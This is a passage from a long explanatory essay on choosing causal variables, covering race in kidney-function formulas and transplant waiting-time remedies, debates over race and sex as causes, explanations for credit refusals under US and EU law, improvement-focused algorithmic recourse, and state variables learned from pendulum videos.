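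Using cystatin C avoids the problem without requiring an explanation of why creatinine differs. A formula using cystatin C alone treated the two groups almost equally, though its individual estimates were no more reliable. The formula combining it with creatinine was the most reliable of the five. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (2024) pooled five tests of such combined formulas and found the same average overestimate of 1.8 for Black and other participants, although the figure for Black participants could plausibly range from an overestimate of 6.1 to an underestimate of 2.6. The main obstacle is that many laboratories cannot yet measure cystatin C quickly and cheaply.

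The 2021 creatinine formula gives the 58-year-old man an estimate of 19.3, whatever his race. If he is Black, he now qualifies for waiting time. But a white man of the same age whose old estimate was 19 now gets 20.4 and no longer qualifies. Nationally, the research group projected that the change would raise the number of Black adults classed as having chronic kidney disease from 4.6 million to 5.2 million and lower the number among other adults from 25.2 million to 22.0 million.

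Which error is worse depends on the decision. An estimate that is too low can bring earlier treatment and an earlier place in the queue, but it can also rule out drugs the patient could safely take. An estimate that is too high can expose a patient to drugs that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys. The table doesn't show how to weigh these harms. American kidney organisations accepted some loss of accuracy to get a formula that treats patients with the same results alike.

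### Giving back the waiting time

Changing the formula did not restore the years of waiting time that Black patients had already lost. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, banned race-based estimates of kidney function from its rules in July 2022. Its board then voted unanimously to correct the waiting list, in a policy that took effect on 5 January 2023. According to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, each kidney programme had a year to go through its list, find Black candidates who would have qualified sooner under a race-neutral formula, and send OPTN the evidence. Those candidates then received the waiting time they would have had under that formula. Programmes must still check every newly registered candidate.

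In the first six months, according to Howell, hospitals completed 6,103 corrections, but only 12 of 232 programmes had certified that they had finished. By June 2025, more than 21,000 candidates had received credit. The median credit was 1.7 years and the maximum was 21.2 years.

A March 2026 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* compared transplant rates among 181,314 candidates before and after the policy. HCPLive reports that the rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings when the policy began (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0), then fell by 0.10 a month. The rate for all other candidates did not change significantly when the policy began, then fell at the same pace. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of the people with restored time had received a kidney by the end of the study.

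The policy was not randomly assigned, and the ban on race-based estimates had taken effect only months before, so restored time may not explain the whole rise. Other candidates saw no similar jump, so a general improvement in transplantation is an unlikely explanation. A doctor not involved in the study said in the same journal that the results suggest other groups were not harmed. There was probably no large harm. Black candidates made up 31% of the total, so if every additional kidney would otherwise have gone to one of the other candidates, that group would have lost about 2.4 transplants per 1,000 listings. The study's interval for them runs from a loss of 1.8 to a gain of 0.7, which excludes a loss that large but not a smaller one.

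Fewer than a third of Black candidates received credit under the policy, which surprised Rohan Khazanchi, who led the study. Some had learned of their illness only when their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier tests to correct. Others could not find the records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026) followed 274 eligible patients at one transplant centre, of whom 109 received credit and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory documents. The remedy therefore worked best for people who had seen doctors regularly for years. *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, a statement from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where Khazanchi works, calls for separate measures to help patients who face other barriers to early kidney care.

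### Are race and sex causes?

In 2021, the two main American kidney organisations justified dropping the factor partly by declaring race a social construct and not a biological one. But social constructs can have effects, as money does, so this alone does not show that race should be left out of a causal model. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) make a more specific objection in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, arguing that causal graphs misrepresent race and sex because the features they show as effects of these categories are part of what the categories are.

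The main example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of men who applied and 35% of women. This gap vanished within departments, and it arose overall because women applied more often to departments with many applicants per place. As a hypothetical illustration, suppose there are only two departments, and mathematics admits 60% of its applicants and English 20%, regardless of sex. If 60% of men and 37.5% of women apply to mathematics and the rest apply to English, the university will admit 44% of the men and 35% of the women.

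Pearl's graph of the case has three arrows. One runs from sex to choice of department, another from department to admission, and a third directly from sex to admission. Pearl treats the direct arrow as the sign of intentional discrimination. To measure it, an analyst fixes the department and changes only the applicant's sex:

direct effect = P(admitted | do(sex = male), do(department = maths)) − P(admitted | do(sex = female), do(department = maths))

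With the invented numbers, this is 60% − 60% = 0. The whole gap of nine points runs through the choice of department.

The calculation assumes modularity, which means that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that could be changed without altering the rest of the graph. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is false of social categories, and they introduce the problem with an example from religion. Suppose a graph shows "Catholic" as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and of believing in the authority of the Pope. If modularity held, all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue, and "Catholic" would still mean what it means now and have all its other effects. But those practices and beliefs help constitute Catholicism, as hydrogen and oxygen atoms constitute a water molecule. They are not effects of it, because a cause comes before its effect and exists apart from it, while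 a thing exists along with its parts.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say the same of sex. They think social expectations and patterns are part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. In our society, for example, people regard mathematics as a male subject, steer boys towards it and expect less of girls who choose it. An analyst who imagines a world where women and men apply to mathematics equally often has changed the meaning of "sex" as well as the choice of department. How an admissions committee would treat women in that world may tell us little about whether it discriminates in ours.

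Hu and Kohler-Hausmann support this with the example of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. She is unfair, but hardly in the way that someone who rejects women is, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If schools and families began to steer people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would become discrimination in the full sense. The direct arrow from sex to admission is therefore so objectionable because of the social patterns that the graph draws as separate arrows. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to diagram what makes up a category before they debate which ways of acting on it are wrong.

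If sex or race is partly made up of social patterns, a graph that lists the category and those patterns as separate causes has the same fault as one that lists total cholesterol and its parts, LDL and HDL, as separate causes.

### Replies from the other side

Several philosophers and statisticians maintain that race and sex are causes. Clark and Madelyn Glymour made that claim the title of a 2014 commentary. As Hu and Kohler-Hausmann summarise this view, being unable to manipulate a variable is no reason to deny that it has effects. For example, nobody can move the Moon, but it causes the tides. Pearl similarly answered earlier critics of modularity that an analyst can stipulate an intervention in the mathematics without being able to perform it.

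This is a good reply to the objection that nobody can change an applicant's sex, but it does not fully answer the argument about constitution, which is about whether the imagined change has a definite meaning. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply to Pearl that removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule turns it into a hydroxide ion, so there is no point in asking how water would then behave.

Experiments provide a stronger reply. In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), the legal scholar James Greiner and the statistician Donald Rubin proposed studying the effects of changing a decision-maker's perception of race, which an experimenter can control. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had already done this in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They sent about 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago,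 assigning the names at random so that differences in qualifications could not explain a gap in responses. Résumés with typically white names brought calls from 9.7% of employers, compared with 6.4% for typically Black names.

A name can suggest social class as well as race, so the experiment does not isolate race perfectly. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also think most interpretations of such studies repeat the mistake they find in causal graphs. An employer who reads "Lakisha" reacts to everything he associates with Black women, and the experiment does not separate race from those associations. But it does not need to separate them to show that changing one line of a résumé changed how employers behaved while society's ideas about race stayed the same.

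Much of the disagreement depends on the scale of the change. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one Catholic can reject the Pope without changing what Catholicism is. Similarly, altering one résumé does not change what race means, and a graph can predict the result. Their objection is stronger when an analyst imagines changing a pattern for everyone, such as by using a model to ask how employers would treat Black applicants if Black and white families had always had the same wealth. It is doubtful that the graph's other arrows would stay the same after such a change.

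Even so, the distinction between direct and indirect effects is still useful to an overseer. If Berkeley's committees had treated identical applications differently, the remedy would have been to change the committees. If the gap came from earlier choices, changing them would have done little, and the university would have had to look at how schools prepare girls and how many places it funds in each department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right that a direct effect of zero does not prove that the process was fair. But they leave open how to decide which features constitute a category. Without a method for that, two analysts could draw quite different diagrams of sex and have no data to choose between them.

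In the kidney formula, the word "race" refers to two variables. The first is a patient's race as a possible cause of his creatinine level. There is no single answer to what his creatinine would be if he were white, because that depends on whether we imagine different genes, a different diet or a different life. The second is the entry "Black" on the laboratory form. Anyone could change that entry, and changing it moved the estimate from 20.9 to 18.0. Recorded race was a definite cause of when patients began to gain waiting time, even though race was only a proxy for whatever raises creatinine.

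### Keeping race out of the model and in the records

The transplant system now forbids race in the formula, but it could not have repaired the damage without records of race. OPTN gave hospitals a list of candidates registered as Black so they would know whose files to check. The comparison of the formulas also depended on such records. If the research group had deleted race from its data as well as from its equation, it would have seen one average error for everyone, in which the 2021 formula's errors of −3.6 and +3.9 would have partly cancelled out. Similarly, researchers found the racial gap in knee pain only because they knew which patients were Black.

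A human concept works better than a biological variable for this purpose, because an auditor looking for the effects of a classification has to use the classification that people applied, including its mistakes. A score based on GATM variants might one day improve the estimates, but it could not show who had lost waiting time, because the old formulas used patients' recorded race, not their genes.

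Leaving race out of a model's inputs also does not guarantee that the model ignores it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. On chest X-rays, the networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99. The obvious explanations they tested did not account for this, since body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55 and the patients' diseases with an AUC of 0.61. The networks could still identify race in images so degraded that a radiologist could hardly recognise them as X-rays.

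Part of the signal may come from how hospitals take and process the images, including which machines they use for which patients, rather than from patients' bodies. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), William Lotter found that settings such as the contrast and the type of view affected the networks' guesses about race. Accounting for the type of view also reduced a known bias, in which models missed disease more often in Black patients.

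A network that can infer race does not necessarily use it to make a diagnosis. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), by Yuzhe Yang, Gichoya and others, found that disease-detection models whose internal states contained more demographic information tended to have larger gaps in accuracy between groups. The researchers could train the models to close these gaps at the hospitals that supplied the data, but the improvement often failed to carry over to other hospitals. A hospital that buys such a model therefore has to measure the model's errors again for each group of its own patients, which requires recording the demographic categories that the model never receives.

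## Reasons for refusing credit

A person turned down by a model has only her own case and the decision-maker's reasons to go on, whereas a hospital can measure a model's errors across thousands of patients. American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, and the rule leans towards reasons based on the model's variables. In February 2025 the European Union's highest court ruled on what explanations people can demand, and its ruling leans towards concepts the applicant understands. Neither requires lenders to tell applicants what would make them more likely to repay a loan.

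### The factors actually scored

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out how lenders must comply. Once a lender has a complete application, it has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give her specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them. The Federal Reserve (1999), then in charge of the regulation, said this notice has two purposes. It helps some people find and fix their credit problems, and it may help expose unlawful discrimination.

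The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers the regulation and publishes an official commentary on it. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors the system scored, and may not leave out any that was a principal reason. In the commentary's example, a lender that refuses credit because of "age of automobile" must disclose that reason even if the applicant cannot see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

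The same requirement applies to human decisions. If a loan officer refuses an application that had passed the scoring stage, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. A lender also cannot give an applicant only the key factors behind her credit score, because she is entitled to the reasons for the refusal, not the score.

The notice can still give very little detail. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The CFPB considers listing more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. It also gives lenders some choice in how they select the reasons. Under one approved method, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who narrowly passed, and reports the factors on which she falls furthest short.

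Two CFPB circulars applied these requirements to complex algorithms. The later one, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), warned lenders using AI not to rely on the checklist in the agency's sample forms when the listed reasons were not the real ones. The agency withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

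The duty to give reasons is still in force. The commentary still contained the car example in August 2026, and the summary of the April 2026 amendments in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* mentions no change to that duty. Under an appendix to the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a lender does not comply by ticking the closest reason on a form if that was not the factor it used. The 2023 circular makes much the same point.

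The April amendments weakened one use of the reasons by removing the "effects test", which covered criteria that look neutral but disproportionately exclude a protected group. Suppose an applicant learns that the age of her car counted against her and suspects that this factor mostly excludes Black applicants. Regulation B now gives her little basis for a challenge unless she can show that the lender meant to discriminate. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the amendments on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them.

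### The Austrian phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in court papers as CK. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and CK asked for it. Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her. But the score it disclosed indicated very good credit, which could not explain the refusal.

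A court in Vienna asked an expert what CK would need. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company was also to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The Vienna court then referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judges held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula alone would not satisfy that right, and neither would a detailed description of every step. A company must explain its calculation even if the calculation is complex.

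The judges added that the Vienna court could decide it is enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the inputs that would have led to another decision. The judgment allows this kind of explanation but does not require it.

The company had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The judges required it to show the data protection authority or a court any material it considers secret. The authority or court must then weigh the company's interests against CK's. The judges also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A judge may therefore see a formula withheld from the customer and can check whether the plain explanation she received is true.

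### How far each rule accommodates the other

Under Regulation B, a lender must list in the notice any factor it scored that was a principal reason for the refusal, whether or not the factor makes sense to the applicant. The European judges focused on the applicant, because the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let her give her view and contest the decision. An explanation she cannot follow does not serve that purpose, even if every number in it is correct.

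Each rule leaves room for both human concepts and the true causal variables. The American notice uses a few short phrases, and a phrase such as "length of residence" names a model input in everyday words. In Europe, the words "actually applied" rule out an appealing account of a calculation that never took place. The judges held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached its actual assessment of CK, including why that assessment differed from the result it had sent her.

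A lender can easily give reasons that are both accurate and understandable when its model's inputs have everyday names. These two aims conflict when a score depends on a pattern in thousands of card payments that has no name. An American lender must then describe the pattern accurately, though the applicant may not understand the description. A European company must give an explanation that is both accurate and easy to follow, and if it can't, that is a good reason to use a simpler model.

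Neither rule refers to the causal variables of the domain, which here are the things that make people repay. Regulation B accepts a factor that only predicts repayment, and the European counterfactual describes a change in the data, which may not correspond to any useful change in the applicant's life.

### One applicant and five outcomes

An invented lender shows why this matters. It accepts applicants who score at least 600, and it uses two inputs:

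score = 580 + 10 × (hundreds of dollars left over each month) − 5 × (age of car in years)

The applicant has $400 left after her monthly bills and a car that is 12 years old, so she scores 580 + 40 − 60 = 560. Suppose that people who just pass have $500 left over and a six-year-old car on average. She is 10 points behind them on money and 30 points behind on the car. By the method in the CFPB's commentary, the main reason for the refusal is "age of automobile". A more informative, counterfactual explanation would be that the lender would have accepted her with a four-year-old car or another $400 a month.

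Now suppose that the car has no effect on whether people repay. It predicts repayment because people with permanent jobs tend to drive newer cars, and the lender does not record what kind of job an applicant has. What matters is the following:

chance of repaying = 50% + 3 points × (hundreds of dollars left over) + 20 points if the job is permanent

Our applicant has a temporary job, so her chance is 62%. The table gives the result of several things she might do.

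| Action | Score | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 560 | 62% |
| Buys a new car with a loan that costs $200 a month | 600 | 56% |
| Clears a debt that costs her $400 a month | 600 | 74% |
| Gets a permanent job at the same pay | 560 | 82% |
| Proves that her car is 4 years old, not 12 | 600 | 62% |

The new car gets her accepted but makes her less likely to repay, because it changes only a proxy in the model while the instalments reduce the money she has left over. Clearing the debt improves both her application and her chance of repaying, because money left over is an input to the model and also a cause of repayment. The permanent job would help her most, but the lender's model has no input for it.

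Proving the car's true age corrects the lender's record without changing how she lives. This is legitimate even though her chance of repaying stays the same, because the lender had scored her on a false fact. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and let them correct any errors.

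### Advice aimed at the outcome

Algorithmic recourse is advice on how to reverse an automated decision. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) distinguish acceptance, where the model's decision changes, from improvement, where the real outcome changes, in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*. Their example is a hospital that uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. Cough drops can hide a visitor's symptoms and get her in without making her less likely to be infected, whereas a vaccination lowers that risk.

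Older methods aim at acceptance. A counterfactual explanation looks for the smallest change in the inputs that would reverse the decision. Causal recourse also takes account of how the inputs affect one another, so it knows that a car loan leaves less money at the end of the month, but its target is still the model's decision. König and colleagues instead calculate the chance of a good outcome if the person takes an action:

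γ(action) = P(good outcome | do(action), what we know about her now)

They then look for the action that takes her the least effort while keeping γ above a chosen level. For our applicant, γ is 0.56 for the new car, 0.74 for clearing the debt and 0.82 for the permanent job. If the level is 0.7, the method recommends clearing the debt or getting the permanent job, whichever is easier for her, provided the lender's causal model includes jobs.

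She also needs the lender to honour the advice. König and colleagues propose that the lender reassess her with a predictor that takes into account what she did. If it accepts everyone whose predicted chance is above t, then

chance of acceptance ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

When t is 0.5, advice that gives her a 95% chance of a good outcome also gives her at least a 90% chance of acceptance. If the chance of a good outcome (γ) is only 74%, the guaranteed chance of acceptance falls to 48%, so the lender would have to recommend more than the bare minimum to make her a firm promise.

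König and colleagues tested the methods on four simulated datasets, which let them work out what would have happened if the same person had acted differently. In the three where people could easily game the model, the older methods improved almost nobody's real outcome. In one of these three, about hiring programmers, the older methods recommended only changes to applicants' profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, such as adding more commits (recorded changes to code). The new method recommended a degree or work experience.

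The new advice took more effort to follow, but it still worked when the model changed. When the researchers fitted other models of similar accuracy to the same data, those models were unlikely to accept people who had followed the older methods' advice, but they accepted people who had followed the new advice at almost the same rate as the original model. This matters because companies refit their models regularly, and an applicant may need a year to act on the advice.

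The experiments assume correct causal knowledge, which lenders rarely have. In the simpler version of the method, a lender needs to know only which variables affect which, but no unmeasured variable can influence both a supposed cause and the outcome. The hypothetical lender could easily violate this condition. If workers with permanent jobs also have more money left over, a lender that ignores jobs will attribute some of the job's benefit to the money, and will overstate how much people would gain by clearing their debts.

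*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) considers what happens when applicants act on the advice and the lender retrains its model on them. It proves, under its assumptions, that the advice stays valid if effects of the outcome, such as Covid symptoms, play no part in it. If many visitors took cough drops, a retrained model would learn that a visitor without a cough may well be infected, and the hospital would stop letting such visitors in. For the guarantee to hold, the hospital must neither recommend changes to symptoms nor let symptoms influence who gets which advice. That can make predictions less accurate, since König and colleagues note that variables people can game are often highly predictive.

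### Familiar but false, accurate but useless

The regulation's appendix gives an example of a familiar reason that is false. Some lenders consider only references from banks and similar institutions. If such a lender tells an applicant that she has "insufficient credit references", she may get one from a finance company, which the lender will ignore. The correct reason, "insufficient bank references", would save her the trouble and let her ask why other references don't count.

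A false reason can even be good advice. If our invented lender left the car out of its notice and cited only "too little money left over", the applicant would clear her debt, become more likely to repay and get her loan. But the notice would have hidden the factor that counted most against her, so applicants could not challenge the lender's use of it. The Federal Reserve's second purpose, exposing discrimination, depends on lenders naming the real factor even when knowing it doesn't help the applicant.

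"Age of automobile" is an accurate reason, but it can harm the applicant if she treats it as advice. The notice need not state whether her car is too old or too new, and if she guesses correctly and borrows to replace it, she and the lender both end up worse off. Other accurate reasons concern things that nobody can change. König and colleagues imagine a person barred from an event because the model associates her country of origin with Covid. She can use that fact only to complain, but it is exactly the information she needs to do so.

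They therefore suggest giving people who want to contest a decision further explanations alongside the advice, and lenders could do the same. The invented lender's letter would state that the age of the car was the main reason for the refusal, that replacing the car would not make the loan easier to repay, and that clearing the debt would make it easier and also bring the score to 600. The lender can make the first statement from the model alone, but for the other two it needs evidence about what makes people repay. A lender may hesitate to send such a letter, because the applicant would naturally ask why it scores the car at all.

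## Pendulums and El Niño: variables computed from raw data

The lender, the hospitals and the radiologists all used variables that people had chosen in advance. A computer program can also look for variables in raw data, such as the pixels of a video or a grid of sea temperatures. Some of the variables that programs have found match familiar concepts and others don't, which raises the question of whether a domain has one true set of causal variables.

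### Counting the variables in a video

Physicists describe a moving system by its state variables, the smallest set of quantities that determine what the system does next. A swinging pendulum has two, the angle of its arm and its angular velocity, or how fast that angle is changing. A colour video of 128 by 128 pixels records 49,152 numbers per frame, but a single frame does not contain the pendulum's state, because a still picture doesn't show which way the arm is moving.

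*Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents a two-stage method for finding how many state variables a system has, and what they are, from video alone.

In the first stage, a neural network compresses two successive frames into a much shorter list of numbers and uses the list to predict the next two frames. If the predictions are accurate, the list must contain what matters about the system's state. It is still far longer than it needs to be, so the researchers estimate how many independent quantities it really holds. They treat the list for each moment of video as a point in space and count the points near it. If the points lie along a line, doubling the search distance doubles the number of neighbours, and if they lie on a surface, it quadruples the number. In general,

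number of neighbours within distance r ∝ r^d

where d is the number of independent variables.

In the second stage, another network compresses the list into exactly d numbers and must be able to reconstruct the whole list from them. Chen and colleagues call these numbers "neural state variables". They needed both stages because predictions failed when they shrank the first network's list directly to d numbers.

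The double pendulum, in which a second arm hangs from the end of the first, was a good test because physicists know it has four state variables, an angle and an angular velocity for each arm. Columbia Engineering (2022) gives the method's raw estimate as 4.7, which means that doubling the search distance multiplied the number of neighbours by about 26, instead of the 16 that four variables imply. The nearest whole number is 5, but Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number, reasoning that positions and velocities come in pairs. The correct answer of four therefore depended partly on human knowledge of physics. The method also found 8 variables for a lava lamp, 8 for an inflatable dancing figure and 24 for a fire, but nobody knows the correct numbers for those systems.

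### What the four variables mean

Chen and colleagues then checked whether the learned variables contained the familiar ones. They trained a small network to compute the double pendulum's angles and velocities from the four learned variables, using measured values for 30% of the data. For comparison, they did the same with four principal components, which summarize the first network's numbers along the directions in which they vary most.

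| Quantity | Error using the learned variables | Error using principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of first arm | 10.3° | 16.9° |
| Angle of second arm | 10.2° | 16.9° |
| Angular velocity of first arm | 88° per second | 197° per second |
| Angular velocity of second arm | 127° per second | 322° per second |

The learned variables clearly capture more of the physics than the standard summary does. According to Columbia Engineering, two of the four variables loosely corresponded to the angles of the arms, but the team could not match the other two to any velocity, energy or combination of known quantities that it tried.

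Both accounts can be right. The small network had all four variables, so it could recover a velocity whose value was spread across several of them. A person who looks for velocity in one variable at a time will not find it. A radiologist would have the same trouble with a knee model whose units jointly determined the size of every bone spur but no single unit represented a spur.

Each time the researchers restarted the program, it returned the same number of variables, but the variables were different. If each set is complete, the sets are different coordinates for the same states, and anyone can in principle translate one into another, just as a navigator can convert latitude and longitude into map grid references. The number of variables stayed the same because it is a property of the pendulum, not of the coordinates. The restarts support this interpretation, which is more modest than Columbia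 Engineering's conclusion that there are alternative ways to describe the universe.

### Working with variables nobody can name

Unnamed variables can still be useful. To forecast far ahead, Chen and colleagues fed the first network's predictions back into it. With lists of 8,192 or 64 numbers, the predicted frames of the double pendulum soon became a blur or an empty background. When the forecast passed through the four learned variables at each step, the pendulum stayed recognisable, because four numbers can represent little else. Single steps became less accurate, however, so the final version takes several steps with the long list and then one with the four variables.

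The variables also helped detect bad forecasts. Chen and colleagues measured how far a sequence of predicted frames departed from how the learned variables normally change. For the systems they could check, this measure rose and fell with the share of frames in which ordinary image software could no longer find the pendulum. Comparing pixels could not replace this measure, because a predicted frame showing only the background can score better than one that clearly shows the arm in slightly the wrong place. An overseer could therefore detect a failed forecast without being able to name any of the four variables, but she could not say what was wrong with it or correct it by hand.

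Chen's later work with two colleagues makes more kinds of analysis possible. The original variables can jump abruptly from one moment to the next, which rules out calculus. Huang, Cho and Chen (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, add two terms to the training objective. One penalises large jumps between successive moments. The network could satisfy that term by giving every state nearly the same values, so the other term rewards spreading the states evenly through the available space. A further network then learns how fast the variables change in each state:

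dV/dt = F(V)

Here V is the set of learned variables. A system at rest has F(V) = 0, so the researchers solved that equation and converted the solutions back into pictures. For the pendulums, the pictures showed the arms hanging straight down. The researchers also calculated how fast each system oscillates after a slight nudge from rest.

| System | True frequency (radians per second) | Estimate from video |
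|---|---|---|
| Weight on a spring | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| Single pendulum | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Double pendulum, faster swing | 14.0 | 16.1 |
| Double pendulum, slower swing | 6.4 | 6.9 |

The estimated frequencies are off by 5% to 19%. Anyone can understand them, even though the variables they come from have no names. This works because any smooth, reversible change of variables leaves these frequencies the same, so a person who asks about such properties doesn't need to decide which set of variables is the right one.

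Interventions are harder. Huang and colleagues added a term to the equation that pulls the learned variables towards their resting values. In the resulting videos, the pendulums swung less and less until they stopped, which none of the original systems did. The videos look plausible, but the added term may not correspond to any brake that an engineer could fit, because it pulls on every variable at once, while friction in a real hinge acts directly on the velocities. Huang and colleagues regard conclusions about a system's long-term behaviour as suggestive until someone verifies them mathematically, since the method uses only the states that appear in the videos.

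### One system, two causal models

The pendulum experiments show that several sets of variables can predict equally well. Causal models also allow more than one set of variables. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* (2007), shows how to translate a causal model, including its interventions, into a different set of variables without losing any information. A causal arrow in one version can be missing from the other.

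Suppose that a farmer spreads A sacks of fertiliser on a field and harvests B sacks of grain, where

A = e₁

B = 2A + e₂

The farmer chooses the amount of fertiliser, e₁, and e₂ is the field's yield without fertiliser. The two are independent. In this model A causes B, because each extra sack of fertiliser adds two sacks of grain.

Now replace B with D = B − 2A. Substituting the second equation gives

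A = e₁

D = e₂

Changing the fertiliser has no effect on D, so no arrow remains. No information is lost, because we can still calculate the harvest from B = D + 2A. If a field has 3 sacks of fertiliser and a harvest of 16, D is 10. When the farmer adds a fourth sack, the first model predicts that the harvest will rise to 18 because fertiliser causes grain. The second predicts that D will stay at 10, which gives the same harvest of 10 + 8 = 18. The second model represents the effect of fertiliser in the definition of D instead of with an arrow.

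*Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends Spirtes's result to linear models in general, and its title alludes to a famous difficulty with calling B a real quantity and D an artificial one. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour "grue", which applies, roughly, to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. The definition sounds contrived, but people who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green". Similarly, a surveyor who measured the soil's natural fertility directly, which is D, would treat D as basic and might consider B, fertility plus twice the fertiliser, the odd mixture.

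### Can interventions or simplicity decide?

Eberhardt asks how far being able to intervene, or preferring simpler models, can help us choose between such sets. In the farmer's case, interventions rule out some sets. Suppose that, besides adding fertiliser, he can drain the field, which adds two sacks to the harvest.

| Action | Using A and B | Using A and D | Using A + B and A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
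| One more sack of fertiliser | A rises by 1, and B rises by 2 as a result | A rises by 1 | The sum rises by 3, the difference falls by 1 |
| Drainage | B rises by 2 | D rises by 2 | The sum rises by 2, the difference falls by 2 |

The last column describes the field as completely as the other two, but neither action changes only one of its variables. Its failure on this test supports Woodward's view that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis. The other two columns pass the test equally well, though, and only one of them has an arrow.

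Physics can sometimes show which variables are the right ones. Spirtes imagines two particles in different places, with positions P₁ and P₂, which could also be described by the mixtures 2P₁ + P₂ and P₁ + 2P₂. If the positions are 2 and 3, the mixtures are 7 and 8. To reduce the first mixture to 4 while keeping the second at 8, someone would have to move the particles to 0 and 4 at exactly the same moment, and no signal could travel between them fast enough to coordinate the change reliably. The positions therefore seem to be the right variables.

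Spirtes doubts that this argument helps in most areas where people look for causes. Inflation and national income do not have separate locations, and neither do two traits of one person's character. Actions such as passing a law or giving a drug are also complicated, and people seldom know in advance which variable an action will change. One drug might lower only LDL, while another might lower total cholesterol without changing the difference between LDL and HDL. For the second drug, the sum and the difference would be more convenient variables than LDL and HDL themselves.

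In the farmer's case, the model with A and D is simpler because it has no arrows. Any linear model whose random terms are independent of one another can be simplified the same way. If we subtract from each variable the effects of its direct causes, only the random terms remain, and no arrows connect them. Always preferring the fewest arrows would therefore lead to models in which no variable affects another, which are no use to a farmer who wants more grain.

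Simplicity is a better guide to which variables to avoid. Spirtes starts from a model in which A causes B and rewrites it with two mixtures of A and B. Once the system has settled, the rewritten model has arrows in both directions between the mixtures and correlated random terms. When he wrote, no known method could reliably learn a graph with both features, even from unlimited data. The mixtures can also be correlated when neither causes the other and nothing causes both. In the particle example, independent positions with the same spread produce mixtures with a correlation of 0.8. A program that treats every correlation as a sign of some cause will search for one that doesn't exist.

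A domain thus need not have a single true set of causal variables. Some sets are still better than others, and causal claims can still be wrong. Whichever variables the farmer uses, a fourth sack of fertiliser brings the harvest to 18, so a model that predicts 17 is wrong. The choice among sets that predict correctly depends on what someone wants to find out. The farmer needs a variable for the harvest because he wants to increase it, while a person buying the land would rather know its fertility.

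### Grouping states by what they do

Causal feature learning builds variables around an outcome from the start. Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, begin with detailed states x, such as maps of the wind, and detailed outcomes y, such as maps of sea temperature. Two states belong to the same group if bringing about either one has the same consequences:

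x₁ and x₂ belong together if P(y | do(x₁)) = P(y | do(x₂)) for every y

The groups are the values of a macro-variable, a coarse variable that distinguishes states only if they differ in their effect on the outcome. The method groups outcomes similarly, putting two together if each intervention on x makes one as probable as the other.

Such groups are not guaranteed to exist. In most imaginable worlds, every wind map would have at least slightly different effects, so each would need its own group. Chalupka and colleagues infer that scientists who talk about macro-variables must assume that many detailed states have at least approximately the same effects.

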